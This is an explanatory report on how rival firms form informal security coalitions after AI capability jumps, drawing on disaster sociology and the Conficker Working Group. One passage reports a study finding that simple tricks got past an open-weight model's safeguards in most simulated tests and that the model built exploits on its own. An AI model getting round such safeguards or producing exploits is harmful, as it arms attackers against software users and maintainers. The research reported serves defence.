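# How informal coalitions of defenders form after sudden jumps in AI capability

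## Why rival firms would defend together, and what a capability shock changes

A defender coalition is a group of organizations, often competitors, that voluntarily act together against a shared threat. It is informal in that no contract obliges members to do the work and nobody can order them to continue. In computer security, such groups have included software companies, banks, universities, unpaid programmers and the registries that run internet address endings such as .com. Often a group forms only because a few people at different firms already know and trust one another.

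The boundary of what counts as an informal coalition is blurry. An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a standing organization through which member firms in one sector share threat information, is more formal. An emergent group, the disaster sociologists' term for a group that did not exist before the emergency and takes on tasks new to its members, can be less formal. Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic launched in April 2026 with partners such as Google, Microsoft and Apple, is a borderline case. Anthropic decided who could join, and the partners had confidentiality agreements, but they joined voluntarily and several compete with one another.

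### Capability shocks

A capability shock is an abrupt rise in what attackers can do that leaves defenders little time to adjust. It can come from a new attack tool, such as the Conficker worm of 2008, which spread by itself between Windows computers. It can also come from the publication of a flaw. Log4Shell had been in a widely used piece of free software for years before it became widely known all at once in December 2021. An AI model can cause a shock too, if it finds flaws or breaks into systems better than the tools attackers had before.

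Conficker and Log4Shell had nothing to do with AI, so how defenders responded to them is evidence about AI incidents only by analogy. The analogy is weakest on the number of problems defenders face. A worm or a published flaw is a single problem, however widespread, while a model that finds flaws keeps finding new ones in everyone's software.

The clearest AI shock so far came in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, independently measured the same jump. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's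 GPT-5.5 account for some of the largest gains in hacking skill since the institute began testing.

### From discovery to installed patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. An exploit is code or a method that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it. In open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, a maintainer, often a volunteer, is responsible for the patch. Remediation means fixing or cleaning affected machines, as opposed to containing the threat.

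A vulnerability goes through five steps before it stops being dangerous: someone finds it, checks it, reports it, patches it and installs the patch. Any of these steps can delay the rest. CERT/CC, a center that brokers vulnerability reports, puts reporting before checking in its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, because the vendor has to check whatever arrives. It also notes that steps can happen out of order or repeat, since every recipient of a report may need to verify it again.

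Finding vulnerabilities used to be the slow part, because it took weeks and few people had the skill. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) measures how AI changed this. Firms with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it.

Checking then becomes the bottleneck, because the people who can reproduce and judge a flaw have too little time. Anthropic publishes running counts of what its models find in open-source software. On November 2, 2026, the list held 37,966 candidates, meaning distinct crashes or suspected flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Most of the unreviewed candidates are probably real too, though the rate could be lower because the firms review the serious-looking ones first.

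Reporting flaws takes substantial work for both sides. Anthropic had confirmed flaws that it did not yet have the capacity to report, and the people receiving reports were also overwhelmed. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) recounts that Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May 2026 that the project's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable." Different researchers were running the same AI tools and sending in the same flaws. Duplicates arise even within one program. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company lowered its totals in November after finding that many of its reports described the same bug twice.

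The open-source numbers look worst for patching. Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, about one in eight. Some of the gap is lag, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But in its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that several maintainers had no capacity to spare and that some had asked it to slow down. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. By contrast, Mosk found that the large companies with access fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, despite the surge in reports. Anthropic's explanation is that companies fix their own code with their own staff, while open-source fixes usually wait on volunteers. If that is right, a coalition that only finds flaws helps large firms but overwhelms volunteers.

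Then someone has to install the patch. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, calls the delay between a patch's release and its installation the "patch gap." Willis (2025), writing for the team, added an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap," in which, for example, a chip maker has fixed its driver software but the companies that build on the driver have not yet added the fix to their own products. Even after an administrator installs a new version of a program, a server can keep running the old one in memory, as Syed and Khan (2026) point out about the web language PHP in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*. This last step is also the hardest to observe. Mosk's data cover what vendors fixed, and he says they do not show whether users installed the fixes.

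### Embargoes and the 90 days

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it and publishing it only later. The agreed period of secrecy while someone prepares the patch is called the embargo. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* dates the center's work as a go-between to 1988. The practice is a compromise, since immediate publication would give attackers a flaw that nobody can yet fix, while permanent silence would let the vendor ignore the problem without its users knowing.

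The usual deadline for disclosing a flaw is 90 days. Project Zero popularized it, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. From 2021 the team used a "90 + 30" version, which gave developers 90 days to produce a patch and users 30 more to install it before the technical details came out. Other finders publish the details about 45 days after a patch. Exceptions are common. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the period shrinks to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, a maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days, and an outside coordinator steps in when nobody answers.

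These practices are customary, and finders set different deadlines for disclosure, whose timing Syed and Khan call a policy decision. China has stricter rules. According to Mosk's summary, they require vendors to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days and forbid researchers to share details with foreign organizations other than the vendor. The second rule would make it hard for a Chinese researcher to join an international coalition.

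Rivals already cooperate in a small way when they keep a vulnerability under embargo, though they sometimes quarrel over it. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* describes how Google and Microsoft fell out in 2015 when Google held to its 90-day deadline and published a vulnerability.

AI models have weakened the case for waiting so long. The 90-day wait assumed that nobody else was likely to find the same bug in the meantime, and that a patch would not give the bug away. Project Zero abandoned both assumptions in November 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that it is reasonable, though imperfect, to assume they do so with no delay. The team therefore dropped the 30 extra days. It now publishes 90 days after the report whether or not a fix exists, and will cut that to 60 days in February 2027 and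 30 in January 2028.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set timelines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 1, 2027. Anthropic says it sees more independent rediscovery of flaws but gives no figure. The duplicate reports Torvalds described are evidence of the same thing from the receiving end.

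The two policies differ. Anthropic still waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so it evidently thinks secrecy after the patch helps users. It also sorts flaws by severity. Project Zero refuses to do this, arguing that severity affects how much harm a flaw does but not whether attackers will find it. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden cut to the deadline would expose users while companies were still speeding up their repairs. They also feared that staff would fix whichever bug had the nearest deadline instead of the worst one, and that companies with no hope of meeting the deadline would stop trying.

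The shorter deadline makes it harder to build a coalition. With 90 days, defenders had time to bring in one firm after another, but with 30 they have much less. Each added firm also increases the risk of a leak, because an embargo depends on few people knowing.

### Who pays and who benefits

Defense benefits everyone, but the burden falls on those who take part. A patch to shared software protects all who run it, including the patcher's competitors and firms that did nothing, while the participants supply the engineers' hours and the money. They also expose themselves, because a firm that works on a flaw with others has to show them where it is weak. Glasswing's partners initially asked for confidentiality, according to Tech Brew. Each firm would do best if the others did the defending, a free-rider problem that economists have studied for information sharing in particular. Individuals who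 find flaws may also hold back. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from a foundation that supports open-source security, warns maintainers that people have incentives not to report flaws, sometimes including cash.

A capability shock changes the incentives but does not remove the problem. Competitors run much of the same code, so a flaw in it threatens all of them, and a firm that waits for others to act may be hit before they finish. Few firms can handle every step from discovering a flaw to installing the fix. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that "no one organization can solve these cybersecurity problems alone." The company was recruiting partners at the time, but the counts above support its claim.

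Defenders also have a visible deadline, the point at which models that anyone can download and run match the best closed ones at hacking. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that these open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It cautioned that this lag did not show whether open models would match the spring's big jump. By late September one had come close. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits on its own, about five months after Mythos Preview, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. Coalitions multiplied in the months between the two models, and Poireault counts at least five new initiatives to secure open-source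 software announced within two months.

The free-rider problem is easiest to manage where there is a control point, a place where a few parties can block a threat for everyone. For example, a domain registry can refuse to register the addresses that malicious software needs, and the developer of a closed AI model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Publishing a model's weights permanently removes the developer's control, as AISI stresses. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as no longer thinking it possible to keep such abilities in friendly hands.

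Some would rather not rely on volunteers at all. Melissa Hathaway, a former US cybersecurity official, argues in an article that Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) excerpts that disclosure must become a coordinated national and international effort, with governments taking part. Whether informal groups are a substitute for that, or a stopgap until it exists, depends on how they have performed. Seven questions allow a comparison across cases as different as a worm and an AI model:

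- What set the coalition off, and how much warning did its members have?
- Who held the remedy? A handful of registries can act in a day. Thousands of maintainers can't.
- Who already knew whom?
- How did the group make decisions, and what happened when a member disagreed or simply did nothing?
- What did it achieve, counted as far as possible in machines protected and not in announcements?
- What did it leave undone? A group can stop an attack and still leave millions of infected or unpatched computers behind.
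- How did it end: did it dissolve, fade away, or turn into a permanent institution with staff and a budget?

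## What disaster research found about groups that form in emergencies

Sociologists studied who joins groups that form in emergencies, and what holds them together, long before such groups defended computer networks. Much of their evidence comes from the Disaster Research Center, which opened at Ohio State University in 1963 and later moved to the University of Delaware. Its researchers went to the sites of floods, tornadoes, explosions and riots, collected logs and minutes, and taped interviews of about two hours each, mostly with middle-ranking and senior officials. The findings apply only partly to rival companies under attack, because the danger was usually natural and the responders were mostly residents and local agencies.

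### Four types of group

Dynes and Quarantelli (1976), in *Organizational Communications and Decision Making in Crises*, sort the groups at work in a disaster by whether they do their regular tasks or take on new ones, and by whether they work through a structure they already had or one that arose in the emergency. These two distinctions give four types, and the paper has an example of each.

| | Regular tasks | New tasks |
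|---|---|---|
| **Old structure** | Established: city police direct traffic around the area that a tornado struck | Extending: a construction company uses its workers and equipment to dig through debris during a rescue |
| **New structure** | Expanding: Red Cross volunteers run a shelter after a hurricane | Emergent: a civil defense director, a state highway official and a colonel from the Corps of Engineers, among others, coordinate a town's response to a flood |

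The expanding type is the least obvious. Running shelters is a regular task for the Red Cross, but the group that will run a particular shelter often exists only on paper before the hurricane. The construction company has the same crew and foremen as the week before, but a different job. A large bureaucracy can contain all four types at once. For example, one department may do its normal work while a few of its staff sit on an unplanned committee.

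A defender coalition most resembles the flood committee, whose members came from separate organizations and answered to different superiors. The Conficker Working Group, which competing firms formed to fight the Conficker worm, belongs in the same category.

Dynes and Quarantelli thought the word "emergent" could mislead, because researchers who use it without explaining it treat new groups as freak events. In their own explanation, a crisis increases the need for coordination, which changes who talks to whom, and the new pattern of communication then changes how people coordinate. If so, the variables that explain a normal organization should also explain much about an improvised one.

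Their paper also lists propositions about organizations under stress, which the center's staff drew from its field studies (301 by then) and from earlier research. People decide faster and at lower levels of the hierarchy. Staff commit colleagues and equipment to jobs outside their organization's usual competence, and their superiors approve afterwards. If decisions come too slowly, new groups are likely to form and do the work. Where legal responsibilities overlap, officials tend to settle things informally, and personal relationships start to matter.

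Dynes and Quarantelli write in their summary that people consult one another less before they act, but one of the propositions in their inventory is that consultation within groups increases. They also warn that the propositions assume all other conditions are similar, although the kind of organization and the kind of crisis clearly affect the outcome.

### Crises in which no group formed

Most researchers who study emergent groups pick places where one exists. They can learn what the groups are like this way but not why they form, because the conditions they find might be just as common in places where no group formed.

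In *Group Emergence in Community Crises* (1969), researchers at the center compared three community emergencies in which new groups formed with two in which none did. They sorted the conditions that favor new groups into social-psychological, cultural and structural "conduciveness", a sociological term for conditions that make a collective behavior possible but aren't enough to cause it. In the usual sense of these words, social-psychological conduciveness concerns what people perceive and feel, such as a shared belief that an urgent need is going unmet. Cultural conduciveness concerns values, such as whether a town expects neighbors to step in or leave it to officials. Structural conduciveness concerns how the community is organized, including which agencies it has, how well they work together and what they don't cover. Forrest (1974), in *Structural Differentiation in Emergent Groups*,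 describes all three as features of the community before the disaster, so on that view much of what decides whether a group will form is already in place when the disaster happens.

Five cases can't establish this. Suppose a researcher finds some condition in three of the five crises. Even if the condition had nothing to do with group formation, there would be a one in ten chance that those three were exactly the crises where new groups formed, because there are ten ways to pick three crises out of five. With seven such irrelevant conditions, independent of one another, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is about 52%, and anyone who has read many long interviews will have thought of more than seven. Five cases are also too few to separate the three kinds of conduciveness, since each may be present or absent, which makes eight combinations.

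A comparison like this can rule out simple explanations. If people in one of the two communities without new groups had felt as much urgency as people in the three where new groups formed, urgency alone would not explain why the groups formed.

*Citizen Groups and Hazardous Waste* (Quarantelli, 1987) reports on a later, larger study, which spent four years on more than 50 citizen groups around the United States, using in-depth interviews and a telephone follow-up a year later. The groups had formed outside any immediate emergency, either to prepare for a hazard or to recover from one. They dealt with hazards ranging from floods to nuclear plants, and ten dealt with hazardous waste sites. The type of hazard made little difference to how the groups behaved.

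Quarantelli found three things especially important in getting a group started: initiative from a few core leaders, an event that people could see as a threat, and supportive activities. An energetic leader usually failed to start a group without a threatening event. It also mattered that potential members learned there was no adequate system for dealing with the danger. A group's appeal weakened when experts openly disagreed about how bad the outcome could be. Most groups were not hostile to the authorities at first, but a majority became so, often because officials had ignored or rebuffed them.

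The paper presents its results as 122 propositions about an ideal type of group, so it describes what was typical but seldom reports how many groups each proposition held for. *A Structural Analysis of the Emergence and Non-Emergence of Citizens' Groups*, which also draws on a nationwide study of citizen groups, examines what distinguishes threatened communities that organize from those that don't. It offers hypotheses about social structure, so the question raised by the five-crisis comparison remained open.

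### How people come to rely on each other

Forrest studied five relief groups that formed during the Southern California brush fires of September 1970. He developed a framework from them and tested it on a sixth group, from a 1971 flood in Pennsylvania. To find groups that might last only a few days, he contacted command posts, the Red Cross and other agencies and asked which needs were unmet. His working assumption was that new groups appear where existing organizations can't or won't meet a need. Since he used this assumption to find his cases, they are not independent evidence for it.

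Twigg and Mosel (2017) provide better support in *Emergent groups and spontaneous volunteers in urban disaster response*, a review of 120 documents, mostly academic papers, from many countries. They conclude that groups are most likely to form when people believe that official organizations cannot cope because decisions are late, agencies are badly coordinated or the needs are too great.

The fire drove out everyone in Harbison Canyon, a community of several hundred families and one of Forrest's cases. When they returned, the president of the women's club called on friends and club members and turned her thrift shop into a relief center. An announcement on radio and television brought in so many donations that the group had to move to the community center. Only five or six people worked there at a time, with little division of labor.

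In Crest, on a nearby hilltop, the fire chief coordinated relief himself, going without sleep, until he called a public meeting. The president of the parent-teacher association volunteered to take charge. She had lived in Hungary during the 1956 revolution and had since run a dress-designing business, and this experience showed in how she ran the relief center. She opened a file on every family that had lost its home, signed every order herself and let nobody else talk to reporters. With ten core volunteers and hundreds of other helpers and donors, the center found churches to pay rent for displaced families. She planned to close it after about a month.

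Both groups formed through existing relationships. The organizers already led clubs, and they first asked people they knew. Quarantelli reports that his citizen groups also formed this way, and Forrest reports it of a group that formed during Detroit's 1967 riots. Two earlier researchers, Form and Nosow, first called such groups "spontaneous" but switched to "emergent" because the members' relationships grew out of ties they already had. The role of existing ties is the most consistent finding in the literature, and it applies easily to computer security.

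Sometimes people have no such ties. Forrest recounts a 1958 study of 800 people stranded in a roadside restaurant by a snowstorm. They needed planning, cooking, medical care and rescue, and they divided the work largely according to what people did in ordinary life. Those who usually led took the lead. Men did the heavy work and women mostly cooked and nursed, as was conventional at the time. Strangers could use each other's occupations to judge quickly, if crudely, what to expect of one another.

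The relief centers also relied on the trust that institutions already had. Harbison Canyon's organizers checked claims against a list of fire victims from the post office. They also named one person to sign for supplies, because the Red Cross and civil defense needed someone who could confirm that a request was real. In Crest, the organizer built a working relationship with one civil defense representative, whose agency then told other organizations about the center, so donors did not need to know her.

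Relying on connections hurts people who have none. After the 2010 earthquake in Port-au-Prince, according to Twigg and Mosel, well-connected groups reached the aid agencies and obtained shelter materials while poorer people missed out. In Tamil Nadu, after the 2004 tsunami, strong local networks sped up recovery for some but made it harder for migrants, Muslims and Dalits (the people at the bottom of the caste system). A coalition of firms that grows out of friendships could easily leave out small companies and volunteer programmers its members don't know.

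### Convergence

Quarantelli (1988), in *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings*, reports that people are far more likely to move toward a disaster than to run from it, though officials often expect the opposite. Panic flight is rare because it requires an unusual combination of a confined space, immediate personal risk, an apparent chance of escape and a feeling of being alone. The movement of people, goods and messages toward a disaster is called convergence. Twigg and Mosel cite estimates that 2 million people, a tenth of Mexico City's population, did some kind of voluntary work after the 1985 earthquake, and that between 630,000 and 1.4 million volunteers came to Kobe in the months after the 1995 earthquake. Such estimates are rough, as the wide range for Kobe shows.

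After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some 30,000 to 40,000 unaffiliated volunteers arrived at the World Trade Center site, and the American Red Cross received 22,000 offers of help in two and a half weeks. On the day of the attacks, commuter boats, tugboats, tour boats and private yachts took hundreds of thousands of people away from the disaster zone and brought in rescue workers and supplies. In the typology, a ferry crew was an extending group because it worked as usual on a new job, while the fleet as a whole was an emergent group.

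The boats may have been so useful partly because each came with its own equipment and people who could operate it. Volunteers on foot often bring neither. Twigg and Mosel list what goes wrong: crowds and vehicles block the roads, and people who come without food or shelter use up what the victims need. Nobody has time to check whether a person who claims to be a doctor is one. After the 2008 earthquake in Wenchuan, a Chinese official complained that troops who should have been doing relief work ended up taking care of the volunteers.

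Messages also converge in a disaster and overload switchboards, according to several propositions that Dynes and Quarantelli collected. Calls for help arrive at several headquarters at once, often from people who don't know that somebody has already asked. Fragmentary reports from many sources tend to exaggerate the damage. Dispatchers cope by turning away messages they would normally accept, and communications staff stop keeping formal records. The Linux security list had the same problem with duplicates when different researchers reported the same AI-found flaws.

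Two of the propositions suggest remedies. One is that checking whether incoming information is valid makes the response more efficient, so it helps to have someone sort reports before they reach the people doing the repairs. The other is that an organization that doesn't tell the public what is going on will get many calls asking, which is awkward for a coalition that has promised to keep quiet under an embargo.

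### Command and improvisation

Emergency agencies have traditionally relied on command and control, with orders from the top and standard procedures for everyone. Many sociologists think this approach misunderstands disasters. Dynes and Quarantelli reject the idea that an organization copes best by making its structure more rigid. In *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, Quarantelli (1993) argues that most problems in the emergency phase come from the organizations trying to help rather than from the victims. He draws on more than 535 field studies by the Disaster Research Center and on work from three dozen countries.

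The sociologists' best evidence concerns who rescues people. Quarantelli estimates that survivors themselves typically save over 90% of those rescued. Twigg and Mosel cite a study of seven settlements after the 1980 earthquake in southern Italy, where untrained villagers saved 90% of those who came out of collapsed buildings alive. Estimates for Kobe range from 60% to 90%. In a survey after the 1999 Marmara earthquake in Turkey, 34% of victims said their main help immediately afterwards came from family, neighbors and their own efforts, and 10.3% mentioned the state.

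These figures show that neighbors get there first, which matters because most of the lives saved are saved within 24 hours. They don't show that neighbors are better at rescue, since neighbors presumably free the people who are easiest to reach, and the professionals who arrive later get the harder cases. Neighbors also know who lives in the building, where they were probably sleeping and how the rooms are laid out. The nearest equivalent in software is the maintainer who wrote the code.

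Quarantelli also finds only a partial correlation between planning for a disaster and managing it well. He thinks this is partly because some plans are poor, and partly because planning and managing are different skills, roughly like strategy and tactics in an army. A plan cannot list in advance the decisions that a particular flood will require.

The case for command includes the damage that convergence does and rescues that went wrong. After the 1995 earthquake in Sakhalin, volunteers without proper equipment made it harder to get people out of the rubble. In Mexico City, a local Red Cross committee sent an official to the disaster zone to stop teenagers from attempting rescues that were too dangerous for them. Agencies also worry about who is liable if a volunteer dies or injures somebody. Even Dynes and Quarantelli, who do not advocate rigid hierarchy, propose that when decision making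 spreads out, the parts of an organization stop coordinating with each other.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the tasks are considered separately. The search of collapsed houses can be divided among hundreds of streets, and the people on one street need to know little about the next. Restoring electric power, testing the water supply, and deciding which district gets help first can't be divided that way. Quarantelli himself says that small groups of citizens cannot do these jobs well, and he says the same of issuing warnings and managing the inflow of outside help. For a defender coalition, patching resembles the search of the houses, because each company can patch its own machines. Setting a publication date or choosing who blocks a malicious address requires one decision that everybody follows.

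Most successful responses have mixed the two approaches. In Kobe, volunteers duplicated one another's work until they created an umbrella group, the Nishinomiya Volunteer Network, which coordinated them and worked with the government to distribute food. After a gasoline explosion in Guadalajara in 1992, officials lent informal rescuers equipment and organized them into semi-formal teams. This cooperation depends on officials being willing. Some local governments in China refused volunteers entry to the 2008 disaster sites because they didn't know which groups to trust, and the Turkish state, after its slow start in 1999, moved to control independent organizations.

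The evidence on these groups is biased. Twigg and Mosel point out that it leans toward a few richer countries and consists mostly of single case studies. Sociologists who admire the volunteers wrote a good deal of it, and researchers are less likely to have studied groups that did nothing useful and disbanded within a day.

### What becomes of the groups

Most emergent groups stop when the crisis does, and some last only hours. Those that last longer change in ways their founders rarely plan. The citizen groups Quarantelli studied grew quickly and then leveled off, and people who joined later were less committed than the founders. The informal leaders usually stayed, and most of the group's experience survived only in their memories, because early members wrote little down and had usually lost those records by the time anyone wanted a history. Many groups incorporated early, often on outside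 advice and without much thought about what it would mean. Groups that stopped functioning did not formally dissolve their corporations, so a listing in a corporate register is poor evidence that a group still exists.

Disasters can also lead to lasting institutions. Volunteers in Kobe later created a national network that was still active after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, and Japan rewrote its disaster legislation to recognize volunteers. In Australia, 22,000 people registered as volunteers with emergency organizations after the 2009 bushfires. But Twigg and Mosel see such bodies as complementing spontaneous groups, which still form in the next disaster.

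### Rivals and an adversary

Dynes and Quarantelli distinguish consensus crises, such as floods, in which nearly everybody agrees on what the problem is, from conflict crises, such as riots. Quarantelli's findings on looting show how strongly this agreement affects behavior. Looting is rare after disasters, and the few who do it are generally outsiders acting alone, whom the community condemns. In the American riots of the late 1960s, residents looted openly and together, with support from their neighbors.

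When a cyberattack hits competing firms, they agree that the attacker is an enemy, but each would also gain if a competitor were hurt more. Even in floods, where organizations don't stand to gain in this way, Dynes and Quarantelli found that crucial information from the first survey of the damage tends to stay inside the organization that collected it. Firms that also have trade secrets and customers to protect are likely to share less.

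Companies lack some of the freedom that residents have. When neighbors break into a locked building to search for survivors, Quarantelli writes, neither the police nor anyone else regards it as a crime. An engineer who enters another company's server to remove malicious software has no such assurance. The engineer may feel just as strong an urge to help, but the employer owns the engineer's time and equipment, and its lawyers may object. Still, the proposition that staff commit resources first and get approval later suggests that a coalition of rivals might start with a few engineers who cooperate before their managers have decided whether they may.

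An adaptive adversary sets security coalitions apart from disaster groups more than rivalry does. Harbison Canyon's organizers went on radio and television to say where they were and what they needed, and a fire could not exploit that information. Attackers can read a coalition's announcements and apply to join. Credentials that disaster agencies have no time to check are a nuisance after an earthquake, but one false member of a security group can expose everything. Security groups usually respond by admitting only people a member can vouch for, which makes them safer but smaller and loses most of the benefit of convergence.

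Security threats are also harder to see than disasters. Twigg and Mosel find that heavy damage seems to draw more people into the response, and after an earthquake anyone can see the damage. A flaw in a server is invisible until somebody exploits it, and at most companies nobody ever does. According to Quarantelli, people usually disbelieve a warning at first and explain the signs away as normal until people they trust confirm the danger. So a security coalition may depend more than a flood committee does on a few respected people who say early that the threat is real.

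There is also no moment when the danger has clearly passed. A flood recedes and the relief center gives its surplus to charity, but attackers whom a coalition has blocked can change their methods and try again. Dynes and Quarantelli propose that decision making changes most right after a crisis begins, then drifts back toward the old pattern. A coalition would have to keep going through that drift, after its members' employers have started asking for their staff back. Disaster research offers little help here. Twigg and Mosel note that very little is known about groups that form in long-running crises or amid conflict.

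## The Conficker Working Group, 2008 to 2010

The Conficker Working Group was an emergent group whose opponent adapted to it. For more than a year, competing antivirus companies, domain registries, universities and volunteers blocked the web addresses through which the worm's author could have sent commands to millions of infected machines. The fullest account is *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the Rendon Group, a consulting firm, based mainly on interviews with 15 members. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the report.

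### How the worm took orders

On October 23, 2008, Microsoft released an emergency patch for a flaw that let an attacker run programs on a Windows computer remotely, without a password. Attackers already had working exploits. The Conficker worm appeared four weeks later. For most of November 20, the research institute SRI International saw about 3,000 infected computers an hour probing its monitoring network. By nine the next morning it was seeing 115,000 an hour. In January 2009, 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch, according to the security firm Qualys. By then a second version of the worm, B, was also spreading through USB sticks and by guessing passwords such as "123456".

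Conficker built a botnet, a network of infected computers that one operator can direct. Earlier botnets took their orders from a few dozen fixed domains, and security firms had learned to block those. Conficker's machines computed new domains every day. Leder and Werner (2009), in *Know Your Enemy*, reconstructed the procedure:

1. The worm contacted a large public website, such as Google or Yahoo, and read the date from the reply.
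2. It put the date into a formula that produces random-looking numbers. Every machine used the same date, so every machine got the same numbers.
3. It turned the numbers into 250 names of 8 to 11 letters, each with an ending such as .com or .info.
4. It looked for a server at each name and downloaded any program it found there, provided the program carried the author's digital signature.

The person or people behind Conficker could run the same formula to learn in advance which domain names the machines would try. They could then update the botnet by registering one of those names and putting a program there. The signature kept anyone else from sending the machines instructions.

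The scheme was weak because anyone who extracted the formula from the worm could compute the lists too, and several researchers did so without much trouble. Defenders could then take control of the domains by registering them first and point them at their own server, called a sinkhole, which records the address of every infected machine that contacts it. A sinkhole cuts the worm's author off from those machines and lets defenders count them. But the defenders had to register every name, every day, because the author needed only one free name.

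### From Srizbi to Atlanta

Defenders had tried this before on Srizbi, a botnet that sent a significant share of the world's spam. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, the company that hosted Srizbi's control servers. Spam fell by 60% to 75% for a time, according to *Conficker Summary and Review*, a set of slides by Piscitello, a security technologist at ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names. Srizbi's machines then fell back on domain names that they computed. The security firm FireEye registered those names first, with help from Microsoft and from Verisign, which runs .com. After about two weeks, FireEye could no longer pay for the registrations, and Srizbi's authors regained control.

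In January 2009 the defense against Conficker was heading the same way. Several researchers were registering its domains by hand and paying for them, and one firm, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 a day. Piscitello (2010), in a longer report also titled *Conficker Summary and Review*, writes that other companies contributed money, but Neustar, the operator of .biz, considered the arrangement "fundamentally unsustainable" and too great a burden on one person.

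On January 28 the Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks malicious software, set up a mailing list for the effort. The list was small, and nearly everyone on it knew the others. Around the same time T.J. Campana of Microsoft asked Rodney Joffe of Neustar for help with the .biz names, and Joffe asked ICANN to waive its fee for each registration, a request ICANN had never received before.

By luck, ICANN was holding a symposium on threats to the domain name system in Atlanta on February 3 and 4, planned without Conficker in mind. ICANN's managers and general counsel attended, as did an FBI agent, Microsoft, several researchers, and the three companies that ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. Version A of the worm used only those five endings, so the three companies could block every domain name it used. They volunteered to do so, and ICANN agreed to consider an exception to its contracts and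 later waived the fees. Many people the Rendon Group interviewed regarded the Atlanta meeting as the working group's real beginning.

Version B used three more domain endings, including China's .cn. Members expected difficulty getting China's cooperation, but the Chinese authorities agreed to help as soon as a public holiday ended. According to some analysts, they even took over domains that were already registered, without checking who owned them. China kept its sinkhole data to itself, and data sharing between China and the United States became a point of conflict in the group.

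Microsoft announced the group on February 12, along with a $250,000 reward for information leading to the worm's author. The press paid much more attention to the reward. By that day the group had registered every Conficker domain for the next ten days.

The daily work was mostly checking domain names, because the formula sometimes produced one that already had an owner and someone had to find out whether the site was real. In early March, researchers noticed that on March 13 infected machines would all contact a domain belonging to Southwest Airlines, which could have slowed its website or shut it down. Southwest redirected the address to one of the group's sinkholes. If nobody could verify a site, the registry took it down, though no law or regulator had given the group the power to do this. The Rendon Group reports that a few legitimate owners complained and soon got their sites back.

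### Version C

The author was evidently following the defenders' work. On February 16, four days after the announcement, a modified B appeared that could receive updates without contacting any domain. Version C, which Microsoft called D, followed later that month. It generated 50,000 names a day instead of 250 and spread them across more than 100 domain endings, nearly all belonging to individual countries. It also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. SRI published an analysis by March 8, which left the group about three weeks to prepare before the new lists took effect on April 1.

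ICANN had never tried to reach all the country registries in an emergency. Some of its contact details were wrong, or led to people who had no authority to act. The working group wrote a standard briefing, which members called the "go pack", explaining the threat and what each registry should do. Some registries said they needed a court order before they could block a name, which can take too long when the list of names changes daily. One accused ICANN of threatening it. The vast majority eventually cooperated, but a few said their national rules did not permit it.

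Meanwhile, in March, the group failed to register some of the domains on its lists for the older versions, and the author used them to move nearly a million machines to C. One member wrote to the others on March 19, "We've lost the battle from a/b to c". The Rendon Group's chronology lists two of these missed domains, on March 10 and 17, but its analysis of what went wrong lists three. The chronology also mentions machines upgrading on March 5, which may account for the difference.

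### What one missed domain costs

| Version | Names generated per day | Names each machine tried | Endings | Machines one open name could reach in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 250 | 250 | 5 | All |
| **B** | 250 | 250 | 8 | All |
| **C** | 50,000 | 500 | About 110 | About 1% |

A machine infected with Conficker A or B tried every name on its daily list of 250. Blocking 249 of them gave almost no protection, because if the worm's author registered the last one, every machine with that version that was switched on that day could fetch a new program.

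The two lists together came to 500 names a day, or about 15,500 in March. Missing two or three of them is an error rate between one in 5,000 and one in 8,000, which would be excellent in most clerical work but was not good enough here. Even at one error in 10,000, the chance of a 30-day month without a miss is only about 22%. Members attributed the March mistakes mainly to human error, since volunteers with full-time jobs had little time to double-check the lists.

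Not every infected machine upgraded. The downloads Leder and Werner knew of came from B's domains, and A computed a separate list of domains. They also note that so many machines contacting a server can easily overwhelm it, which may have limited how many Conficker's author reached.

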